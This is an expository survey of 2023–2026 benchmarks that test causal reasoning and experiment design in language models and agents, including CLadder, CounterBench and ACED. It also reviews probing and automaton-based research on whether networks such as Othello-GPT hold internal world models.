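Zhijing Jin and other researchers released CLadder in 2023 to produce such cases automatically. The program chooses a causal graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities, then turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question. It calculates the correct answer from the graph and probabilities. A question based on the medicine example would describe the three arrows, state some recovery rates and ask whether treatment increases the chance of recovery.

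CLadder has ten types of question across Pearl's three levels. One type is about the average effect of a treatment, which is ten percentage points in the example. Another is about the treatment's effect on the people who actually received it. In the example, 58 per cent of them recovered, and 48 per cent would have recovered untreated. Some versions replace ordinary words with nonsense or use relationships that defy common sense, such as a room being dark because someone has a brother.

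The early scores were low. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested older models on newly generated questions. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5 per cent and GPT-4 scored 71.0, compared with about 50 for guessing.

Corr2Cause, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests the opposite inference, from correlations to causes. Each question describes a system of two to six variables with no hidden causes, states which variables correlate, and proposes a causal conclusion. Suppose a question states only that A correlates with B. Either A → B or B → A would produce that correlation, so "A directly causes B" does not follow.

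Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Only one graph fits, A → C ← B, so "A directly causes C" follows. C is called a collider, or common effect. The program that builds the benchmark lists every graph, groups those that imply the same correlations, and marks a conclusion as valid only if it holds for every graph in the group. This produced more than 200,000 questions.

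Only about a fifth of the conclusions are valid, so a model could get about 80% right by rejecting everything. The main score is therefore F1, which is high only if a model accepts most of the valid conclusions and few of the invalid ones. Random guessing scored 20. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29 and the best of 17 models scored 33.

Training on the benchmark raised one small model's score to 95, but the score fell to 55 when the researchers rephrased the conclusions and to 68 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Neither change altered the logic, so the model had partly learned the wording.

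Later work improved on the untrained scores without such training. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues guided models through the steps of a standard algorithm one question at a time. All five models they tried improved, and the gains persisted with new names and phrasing. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) similarly split the task into stages for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

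### What a high CLadder score proves

By 2026, GPT-5.5 with reasoning enabled answered 94.7 per cent of CLadder questions correctly. In October, Clarke and colleagues published the most thorough study so far of what such a score means. They generated 9,866 new questions, so that no model could have memorized them, and looked for ways to answer them without causal reasoning.

Many questions about average effects state the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether the treatment increases the outcome. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. This shortcut uses only the first two probabilities, though some questions contain as many as seven.

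This shortcut fails on the medicine example. A question might give recovery rates of 72 per cent for untreated patients and 58 per cent for treated patients. Comparing these rates suggests that the medicine is harmful, but it raises recovery by ten percentage points. CLadder must contain few reversals of this kind, because the shortcut works so often on it.

However, the comparison would happen to give the right answer if the question began with the rates for mild patients, 80 per cent untreated and 90 per cent treated. A designer could prevent this by making the medicine harm one group and help the other by more than it harms the first. For example, if 75 per cent of treated mild patients and 60 per cent of treated severe patients recovered, treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 67.5 per cent, still higher than the 60 per cent from treating no one.

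To measure how many CLadder questions can be answered using shortcuts, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether phrases like "more likely" appeared. It had no information about the causal graph. After training on some of the questions, it answered 87 per cent of the others correctly.

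| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

Collider questions are easy for the forest because the answer CLadder marks as correct depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does not, whatever the numbers are.

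Language models might have learned such patterns too, because copies of CLadder have been on the web since 2023. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably been trained on little or none of it. The models initially scored between 52 and 64 per cent. After training on only 2,000 examples, all four exceeded 80 per cent, and after 16,000 they all exceeded 94. New questions from the same program do not prevent this kind of contamination, because a model can learn the patterns in the program's output.

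The researchers also deleted information from the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph reduced the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

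Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely exploiting superficial patterns from training. The deletions show that a model can score well on CLadder without using everything a formal calculation needs. But many of the stories use ordinary words, so a model could often guess the missing graph. For example, almost anyone who read about severity, treatment and recovery would assume that severity came first. Common sense about which treatments help could also explain part of the score when the probabilities are missing. A model that fills gaps this way is relying on causal facts, which is different from both formal reasoning and exploiting word counts.

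The results by type also fit poorly with the idea that GPT-5.5 simply uses the forest's shortcuts. On effects among the treated, it scored ten points below the forest even with reasoning. On counterfactuals that involve no chance, it got 94 per cent, while the forest did no better than guessing. Switching on reasoning added 24 points there, as one would expect if the model were working through the steps. It could still be using subtler patterns that the forest missed, but nobody has identified any.

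### Conflicting results on CounterBench

If a model has learned to reason about causes, it should also do well on similar questions from another source. CounterBench, by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), has 1,200 counterfactual questions, each about five to nine events with nonsense names. In one question, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads to Wrox through a chain of further effects. The model has to say whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, and so Plog occurs and starts the chain. One model left out the "absence" and concluded that no Druk meant no Plog.

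Two doctoral students who knew causal inference correctly answered 97.75 per cent of a sample of 200 questions in four hours. GPT-4o got 52.8 per cent with an ordinary prompt, which is close to guessing because half the answers are "yes". It got 75.8 per cent when told to build the causal graph and reason in steps, and 89.4 per cent with a more detailed procedure that also checked its own results.

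Clarke and colleagues reported that all the commercial models they tried, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent on CounterBench. They concluded that success on CLadder does not generalize. However, *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported CounterBench scores of 77 to 86 per cent for six leading models, with GPT-5.5 at 84.

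The prompt may explain part of this difference. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which prevented models without reasoning from tracing a chain of nine events before answering. That doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.5 got only 50.3 per cent with reasoning, since it could have traced the chain first. A model scores exactly 50 per cent if it gives the same answer to every question, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five question types in the original study. The models here may have done something similar, perhaps because they allowed for causes the question did not mention.

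The higher scores are better evidence of what GPT-5.5 can do, because a bad prompt can easily hide an ability, while 84 per cent on a balanced set of questions is very unlikely to be luck, though it could reflect shortcuts. The random forest trained only on CLadder got 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, although the questions resemble the CLadder counterfactuals on which it had done no better than chance. So CounterBench must contain patterns of its own, and the evidence that the models' success does not carry over is much weaker than the evidence that CLadder has shortcuts.

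### What-if questions with no single answer

Many real counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, have no fixed list of variables. Wang and colleagues collected 220 of these questions, on subjects from planetary physics to the history of empires, mostly by rewriting ones from public websites. Models answer in ordinary prose, and any conclusion is acceptable if the answer keeps to the premise and explains how one thing leads to another.

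GPT-5.4 marks the answers in two ways. It breaks each answer into claims and causal links, and calculates the share of links that the answer itself clearly supports. It also rates the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether it covers the important mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two results on a 100-point scale.

GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four models scored between 52 and 56. The most common fault in answers that scored below 60 was an unsupported causal step, which occurred in about half of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 60 to 70 per cent of the other models'. GPT-5.5 seldom drifted from the premise, but the other models did so in 30 to 39 per cent of their low-scoring answers.

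The marking is reasonably reliable. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with human marks, compared with 0.94 between human markers, and a different model as judge ranked the six systems in the same order. An answer that only restated the question earned 6 points. But Wang and colleagues warn that their measure of causal links does not test whether those links are true, so a coherent but mistaken account of a world without smartphones could do well on that half of the score. The study also reports no score for people, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 is not evidence that it reasons about such questions worse than a well-informed person.

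Both studies also left out the strongest systems of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and its successors. The newest model Clarke and colleagues tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the newest Wang and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5. A near-perfect CLadder score from one of the later systems would be weak evidence of causal understanding, because a program with no information about the causal graph already scores 87 per cent.

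Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the question-generating program private and comparing every model with a simple one trained on the public data. A tester could also ask about the medicine twice, with the same recovery rates but the arrow between severity and treatment reversed. A system that reasoned from the graph would recommend the medicine in one case and advise against it in the other.

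## Causal understanding tested by experiment

A CLadder question supplies the recovery rates, and the solver only has to combine them correctly. The doctors who treated those patients had to decide whom to compare, what to record and whether to run a trial. Choosing which evidence to collect is a different ability from using it, and in 2026 several research groups built tests that require an AI agent to make that choice.

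### Choosing which evidence to collect

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) has a small example in which an agent looks for the direct causes of growth. In the hidden model, humidity affects pressure, pressure affects growth, and an unobserved variable affects both humidity and growth. Humidity would therefore look like a direct cause in the records alone. It can also look like one in an experiment, because growth changes when the agent sets the humidity. To find out that humidity affects growth only through pressure, the agent has to set humidity to different levels and compare cases that end up with the same pressure. It can set only one variable at a time, and only four times in all.

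A question such as whether humidity affects growth specifies which comparison to make. An agent that has to find the causes itself must also decide which variables to test, what to hold fixed, how many samples to buy from a limited budget, and when to stop.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a model can infer causes from experimental data and whether it can plan the experiments itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given experimental data from 15 simulated systems and asked to name the direct causes of an outcome. It named exactly the right causes in 14 systems when the experiments had changed one variable and held the others fixed, but in only 9 when the other variables had been free to respond. In another test, the model was given the correct causal graph and had to plan its own experiments to measure the size of each effect. It ran no controlled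 experiments in any of 15 attempts.

In systems with linear effects, Liu and colleagues attributed 94 per cent of the errors they could classify across 13 models to the design of experiments rather than the interpretation of results. That figure probably makes interpretation look easier than it is, because they assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong. A model that never tests a variable has no chance to misinterpret the result.

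Making the budget 125 times as large raised the share of systems solved from 17 to 78 per cent, mostly by letting agents test more variables. Even with the larger budget, only 15 per cent of attempts included a controlled experiment. Three models ran such experiments when given a written five-step procedure, and they then solved 87, 73 and 40 per cent of the systems. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and solved all 15 systems.

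An agent can also make good predictions from a bad causal model. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies measurements of one crystal and predicts the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 got 92 per cent of the predictions right but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for recovering the arrows of the causal graph. When it could both observe and intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80 per cent and its graph score rose to 0.80. Agents typically left about half of their experiments unused, so the limit on experiments was not the main problem.

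### Repairing a greenhouse

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues published the *ACED* test in October 2026. In its main part, ACED-REPAIR, the output of a production system such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a clinical ward has dropped, and the agent has to find out why and recommend a fix.

A program first builds a structural causal model of the system, which is hidden from the agent. In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day when the ideal is about 26. This locks up nutrients, which damages the leaves and reduces the yield. The agent receives a readable report that gives the time the loss began and lists about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, with their units and usual levels.

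Some controls, called levers, act on the cause. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The program assigns these roles at random, so irrigation may fix the problem in one greenhouse and have no effect in the next.

On each turn, the agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on 400 new units, run code on the data so far, or give its answer. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns. It sees only the latest result and its own notes from the previous turn, but its code can read the older data.

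The grader then tries the recommended fix on the hidden model and calculates the benefit:

benefit = (output with the agent's fix − output with no fix) ÷ (output with the best fix − output with no fix)

Suppose output is 60 with no fix, 100 with the best fix and 94 with the agent's fix. The benefit is (94 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85. The pass mark is 0.9, which requires an output of 96, so this fix fails. A fix that does harm scores zero. "Output" here means the true objective, which the agent never observes. In some worlds, one control raises the reported figure without improving the true one.

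Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if the agent also explains the problem. The agent has to name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the decoys (signals that correlate with the output without causing it) and say which way each lever works. The explanation score is the average for these items, and the pass mark is 0.8. With one lever and two decoys, an agent that misses one decoy but gets everything else right scores (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.83, and passes. If it also names a false decoy, its score for decoys drops to a third and it fails with 0.78.

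### Which repairs defeat every model

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 54 worlds. They accepted GPT-6 Astra's answer in 43 per cent of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17 per cent, averaged over three runs. Two smaller Claude models scored a little above 10 per cent, and the other seven scored below 4 per cent. The order of the top two is uncertain, because Sol's three runs on the same worlds gave 43, 22 and 31 per cent.

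Each world has one of nine causal structures. The table shows how often the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right.

| What makes the world hard | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| A selection process has filtered the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The records suggest moving the lever the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
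| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| One control improves only the reported figure | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Both too little and too much of the fix fail | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The Opus figures come from 60 worlds per structure. The figures for the GPT-6 models come from six worlds tried three times each, so 6 per cent is one success in 18 attempts.

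When two independent causes lower the output, an agent can correctly identify one and still fail. If each cause takes 20 points off the output, fixing one raises it from 60 to 80, a benefit of only 0.5. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both. The GPT-6 models can combine controls, since they often solved worlds in which two controls work mainly in combination. They may have stopped early here because fixing one cause had already produced a large improvement.

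A treatment that helps only one subgroup is hard to find because its average effect can be close to zero. The agent has to measure a marker that separates the groups and recommend the treatment for only one of them. These worlds also contain a second cause that needs its own fix. Opus 5.5 wrote the correct subgroup policy in three worlds but left out the fix for the second cause each time. The near-zero scores are therefore poor evidence that models cannot find subgroups.

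Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. These figures are percentages of worlds in each model's first run:

| | Tested a lever on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
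| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever but usually failed afterwards, most often because they lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus often didn't test any lever in isolation. When it found a fix, it usually couldn't explain it correctly. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95 per cent of the time, so recognizing success was seldom the problem.

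### Why good answers to questions don't guarantee repairs

The other part of the benchmark, ACED-QUERY, also has hidden models, but the agent answers a question about them. Some questions are yes-or-no, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 AI models answered at least 96 per cent of these correctly in at least one of the setups that Chen and colleagues tried. In 70 harder tasks, the agent lists all the causes or effects of a variable, or chooses an action that satisfies a condition such as not harming a protected group.

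Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96 and 100 per cent on the yes-or-no questions and up to 90 per cent on the harder tasks, but it almost never repaired anything. Each yes-or-no question specifies which variable to change and which to watch. In the greenhouse, the agent has to choose from 25 controls, which form 300 possible pairs, each with a range of doses, and it has only 15 experiments. A model could therefore fail by choosing the wrong groups to compare, even if it is excellent at comparing two groups.

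GPT-6 Astra had the opposite pattern, coming first at repair but thirteenth of 17 on the harder ACED-QUERY tasks. On the yes-or-no questions, it scored 94 per cent when it could write code in a single loop, but 62 per cent in a setup that split the work into separate planning, analysis and interpretation stages. The 62 per cent must therefore partly reflect the setup, and Astra's low rank is unlikely to mean that it understands simple causal questions less well than Gemini does.

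The agent also has only four turns in ACED-QUERY, and a request that the software can't interpret uses up a turn. The software accepted 94 per cent of requests from Claude models and 79 per cent of those from all other models. Chen and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the GPT-6 models, but rejected requests could account for some of their low scores.

### A simple script and a better memory

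A short script fixed 51 per cent of the worlds, almost as many as the best model, Astra, which fixed 53 per cent. Random trials fixed 13 per cent. The script takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose of one or two of them. Correlation is misleading in many of these worlds, but the script uses it only to decide which controls to test. Because it tries both directions, it can recover when the correlation suggests the wrong direction.

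A working fix on its own is weak evidence of causal understanding, because a script with a fixed search routine finds one in about half of the worlds. The script could not explain its fixes well. It also never solved a world with two independent causes or a subgroup, so success in those worlds would be much stronger evidence.

Classical methods also did well in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), which tests how well systems recover causal graphs. A standard algorithm scored 42.7 per cent, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 31.7 and GPT-5.4 with 22.9. Randomly generated graphs scored 23.6, slightly more than GPT-5.4. Deb and colleagues describe these results as a check on the benchmark itself, which they plan to recalibrate.

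The comparison between Astra and the script is not quite fair to Astra, because the script keeps all its data in memory. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the full conversation available on every turn. Astra's fix rate rose from 50 to 65 per cent and its acceptance from 41 to 56, while Qwen3.8-27B's acceptance rose from 4 to 19. Opus found more fixes but explained hardly any more of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance did not change. The size of each gain is uncertain, because these are single runs and Sol's results had varied by 20 points when nothing was changed. Discarding a model's reasoning between moves also lowered its score on ARC-AGI-3.

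More experiments helped Opus. When it could run 30 instead of 15, its acceptance rose from 17 to 30 per cent.

### Knowing when the data can't answer

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests models on data that somebody else collected, which data scientists often have to work with. Every model gets the same story and the same data, and cannot run experiments. The model writes code to analyse the data, and sometimes the correct response is that it can't answer the question.

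In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the soil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument, which means that it influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. With some further assumptions, an analyst can use the subsidy to estimate how much irrigation increases erosion for farmers whose decision to irrigate depends on it. The average effect for all farmers may be different, and the data don't determine it, although several models answered that they do.

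Leban and colleagues gave 12 models a 100-task exam, with a mix of problems based on real research, and a harder 200-task exam. The models recovered the causal graph from the story perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, but they found it much harder to decide whether the question could be answered from the graph. On the first exam, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered all the right-or-wrong questions that had an answer, but made the correct decision in only 60 per cent of the cases that tested whether to abstain. For Kimi K3, the figures were 96 and 34 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 96 per cent on both. Each run had only about 16 abstention cases, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

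Models were also too confident in their estimates. The ranges they gave should have contained the true effect 95 per cent of the time, but did so only 39 per cent of the time. Most of the ranges that missed were centred in roughly the right place but were too narrow. This weakness helps explain why Astra came first on the first exam but fourth on the harder one, where noisy measurements replaced many of the variables. Astra still had the most correct answers to right-or-wrong questions, at 90 per cent, but GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher overall because they did better on the numerical estimates.

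### Designing a study of a real policy

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 744 published studies of policies such as tax cuts and student loans instead of simulated worlds. The model reads about a policy, its setting and the aim of the research, then proposes a study. It must choose a statistical method, define the groups to compare, pick the variables and justify the design. A 45-point marking scheme gives partial credit for agreement with the published study, and the final score is the total rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

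To limit contamination, the main results use only the 74 studies published in 2025. GPT-5.1 did best, with a total score of 0.578, but scored only 49.3 per cent on the choice of method. Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a system of seven agents in which one proposes a theory, another chooses a method, others simulate data and run the analysis, and a critic sends bad designs back. STRIDES raised GPT-5.1's total score to 0.665, but its score for choosing a method rose only to 51.5 per cent.

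Those scores for method are less impressive than they first appear. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. A program that always named this method would match the published choice 57 per cent of the time. However, a different choice is not necessarily a mistake, since researchers can often study the same policy in several valid ways. The test measures agreement with the original researchers' choices, and nobody carries out the proposed studies to check whether they would give the right answer. The models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or its successors would perform.

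### Whether random roles are fair

A real grower with a failing greenhouse and 25 controls would use what she knew about plants to choose two or three to test first. In ACED-REPAIR, this knowledge does not help an agent guess which control matters, because the controls have realistic names but random roles. It could even do harm if the agent spent its first five experiments on controls that would matter in a real greenhouse.

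Without random roles, a tester can't tell whether an agent learned a cause from its experiments or remembered it. Yang and colleagues add that remembered facts are of little help with questions that no scientist has answered yet. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that in real research, too, agents should help with the analysis but not supply causal links themselves, because an association in text can be mistaken for evidence.

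To prevent recall without random roles, Liu and colleagues give their variables meaningless names, so an agent's knowledge neither helps nor misleads it. Leban and colleagues instead check that each name is plausible given the hidden graph, which makes ordinary knowledge a reasonable guide.

ACED-REPAIR is a fair test of whether an agent can learn from experiments when its expectations are unreliable, and a high score is good evidence that it can. A low score is weaker evidence about how the agent would do in a real greenhouse, where knowing about plants would narrow the search. Chen and colleagues suggest adding worlds in which such knowledge helps without giving away the answer. They could also run the existing worlds with meaningless names, and a rise in a model's score would mean that the realistic names had been misleading it.

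## What counts as a world model, and how to look for one inside a network

The short script that did so well in ACED-REPAIR had no representation of how the systems worked, so success at a task is weak evidence of a world model unless the task requires one. Researchers have looked for world models more directly, by reading a network's internal activity or by checking whether its outputs fit a single consistent world. What they should look for depends on how "world model" is defined.

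### Four definitions and four cases

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality, which it uses to try out actions before taking them. An engineer does something similar by testing a model of a bridge.

In a June 2025 essay, Gary Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of the things in some part of the world. An accurate record of where those things are would qualify, even if it predicted nothing.

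In reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards, a world model is a predictor that takes the current state and an action and gives the probability of each possible next state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) counts any such predictor as a world model if its errors stay below a stated limit.

Under the weakest definition, any good predictor has a world model, because it could not predict well without somehow reflecting how the world works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people can see a world model even in a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that such a controller acts without randomness,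 and that it could take the same action in every state. By that standard, even a heater with its switch stuck on could count as a model of the room, so the definition can become almost empty.

The table applies the four definitions to four cases.

| | Small-scale model for trying things out | Lasting, updatable record | Next-state predictor | Any good predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program that searches ahead | yes | yes | yes | yes |
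| Library database | no | yes | no | no |
| Language model that usually plays legal chess | unclear | doubtful | partly | yes |
| Person with mistaken folk physics | yes | yes | in familiar cases | in familiar cases |

A traditional chess program keeps a board in memory, updates it after every move and tries out possible continuations on it. Some neural networks also look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess engine Leela represents good future moves internally and uses these representations in some positions. But Leela receives the whole board as input, so this is not evidence that it can keep track of the board from move to move.

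A library database records which books are out and stays correct for years, but it can't predict what will happen if the library doubles its fines.

It is hard to decide whether language models have a world model of chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that every GPT version it tested made illegal moves least often in familiar kinds of position and most often in unfamiliar ones. A program that applied the rules of chess would be equally reliable in both. The models probably combine partial knowledge of the rules with knowledge of the moves people usually play.

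Someone who thinks that a ball will keep curving after it leaves a curved tube has a model that is wrong but stable and usable for planning. Craik's and Marcus's definitions can both count this as a world model. The next-state definition counts the model only where its predictions are accurate, so it excludes the curved tube but, for most people, includes nearly every other situation.

The definitions disagree so much that "language models have no world model" can be true in Marcus's sense and false in the weakest one.

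### Reading and editing a board

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't include these changes, so anyone using it to find the legal moves has to work out the current state of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test for memorization, they removed every training game that began with the move C5, about a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on the remaining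 games still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then looked for the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They used probes, which are small separate programs that learn to predict something from those numbers, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained network. This comparison matters because a probe might work out most of the board itself, even if the network had not.

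A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network used the information about the board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. They counted as errors each legal move the network left out and each illegal move it included. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

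These edits are better evidence of a world model than the low rate of illegal moves, because they show that the network's representation of a square helps determine what it predicts, even for boards unlike any in its training.

Probes that took a weighted sum of the activations had error rates of at least 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. When the probes classified discs this way instead, they were correct for 99.6 per cent of squares. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

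They also found a limit to the board's role. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct full board, so it must have had other ways to find some of those moves. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a network can often find legal moves without the whole board.

### One board or many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, objects that the network may have no compact understanding of Othello. Its authors found that Othello-GPT seems to work out the board from many rules, each for a small area. Under one rule, roughly, if somebody plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. In three of the eight layers, some neurons reliably detect the disc patterns that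 make a particular move legal. These neurons cover 75 per cent of the 1,036 such patterns. The authors' best guess was that the network uses many independent rules of thumb, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them.

One reader replied that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, which would look like a jumble too if they all ran at once. Another pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board takes up to 60 steps in sequence, while the network has only eight layers. Using many local rules may therefore be close to the best solution available to it.

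The editing results still hold despite this objection, because a network can use local rules to compute a board and then use the board to choose moves. But the objection weakens the claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. A person who knows the game could play on a board with 100 squares, but a network with separate rules for each area would have no rules for the added squares.

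Other language models have learned the Othello board layout, as Othello-GPT did. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them had learned it.

In other networks, the link between what a probe can read and what the network does is weaker. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), researchers used specially chosen games to make chess networks predict illegal moves. A probe usually still read a board on which the move was illegal, especially in networks trained on a lot of data, so the correct board was in the activations but the prediction did not follow from it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), probes could perfectly separate ordinary boards from ones that no legal game could reach, yet the models kept producing moves as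 usual. This example is only suggestive, because the models had never been trained to flag impossible boards and the probes could partly rely on the number of pieces.

### Two histories, one state

Other tests need no access to activations. They treat the world as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the tests follow from two requirements:

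- If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- If two histories lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that tell those states apart after one history and not the other.

A bottle that holds two cups of water is a made-up example. It starts full, and two actions are possible. "Pour" takes out one cup, and "refill" fills the bottle to the top.

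| State | Can one pour? | Can one pour twice in a row? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | yes |
| Half full | yes | no |
| Empty | no | no |

The history "pour" leaves the bottle half full, and so does "pour, pour, refill, pour", so a model should allow one more "pour" after either history, but not two. A model that allows "pour, pour" after the longer history but not after the shorter one is treating one state as two. The researchers call success on this test "compression".

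The history "refill" leaves the bottle full, and the history "pour" leaves it half full. Both actions are possible from either state, so the next action alone can't reveal the difference. The shortest continuation that can is "pour, pour", which is possible only from full. A model that gives the same answer about "pour, pour" after both histories has treated two states as one, which is a failure of distinction.

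Vafa and colleagues report distinction as recall and precision. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also uses to tell two states apart. A model that confused a full bottle with a half-full one but recognized an empty one would have a recall of 0 for that pair of states and 1 for the other two pairs, or two thirds on average. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

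The example also shows why checking that a model's next move is legal is not enough. A model that always predicted "refill" would never make an illegal move, yet it would have no representation of the water. Vafa and colleagues give a larger example, a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows in which the players fill the whole board. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

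### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between such points as lists of compass directions. Three networks learned to predict the next turn: one from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random routes.

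The networks looked impressive. Almost every next turn was legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network that had trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. The new tests gave much worse results:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current location | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
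| Shortest, altered distances | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied. The maps contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the rate that the network trained on random routes made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

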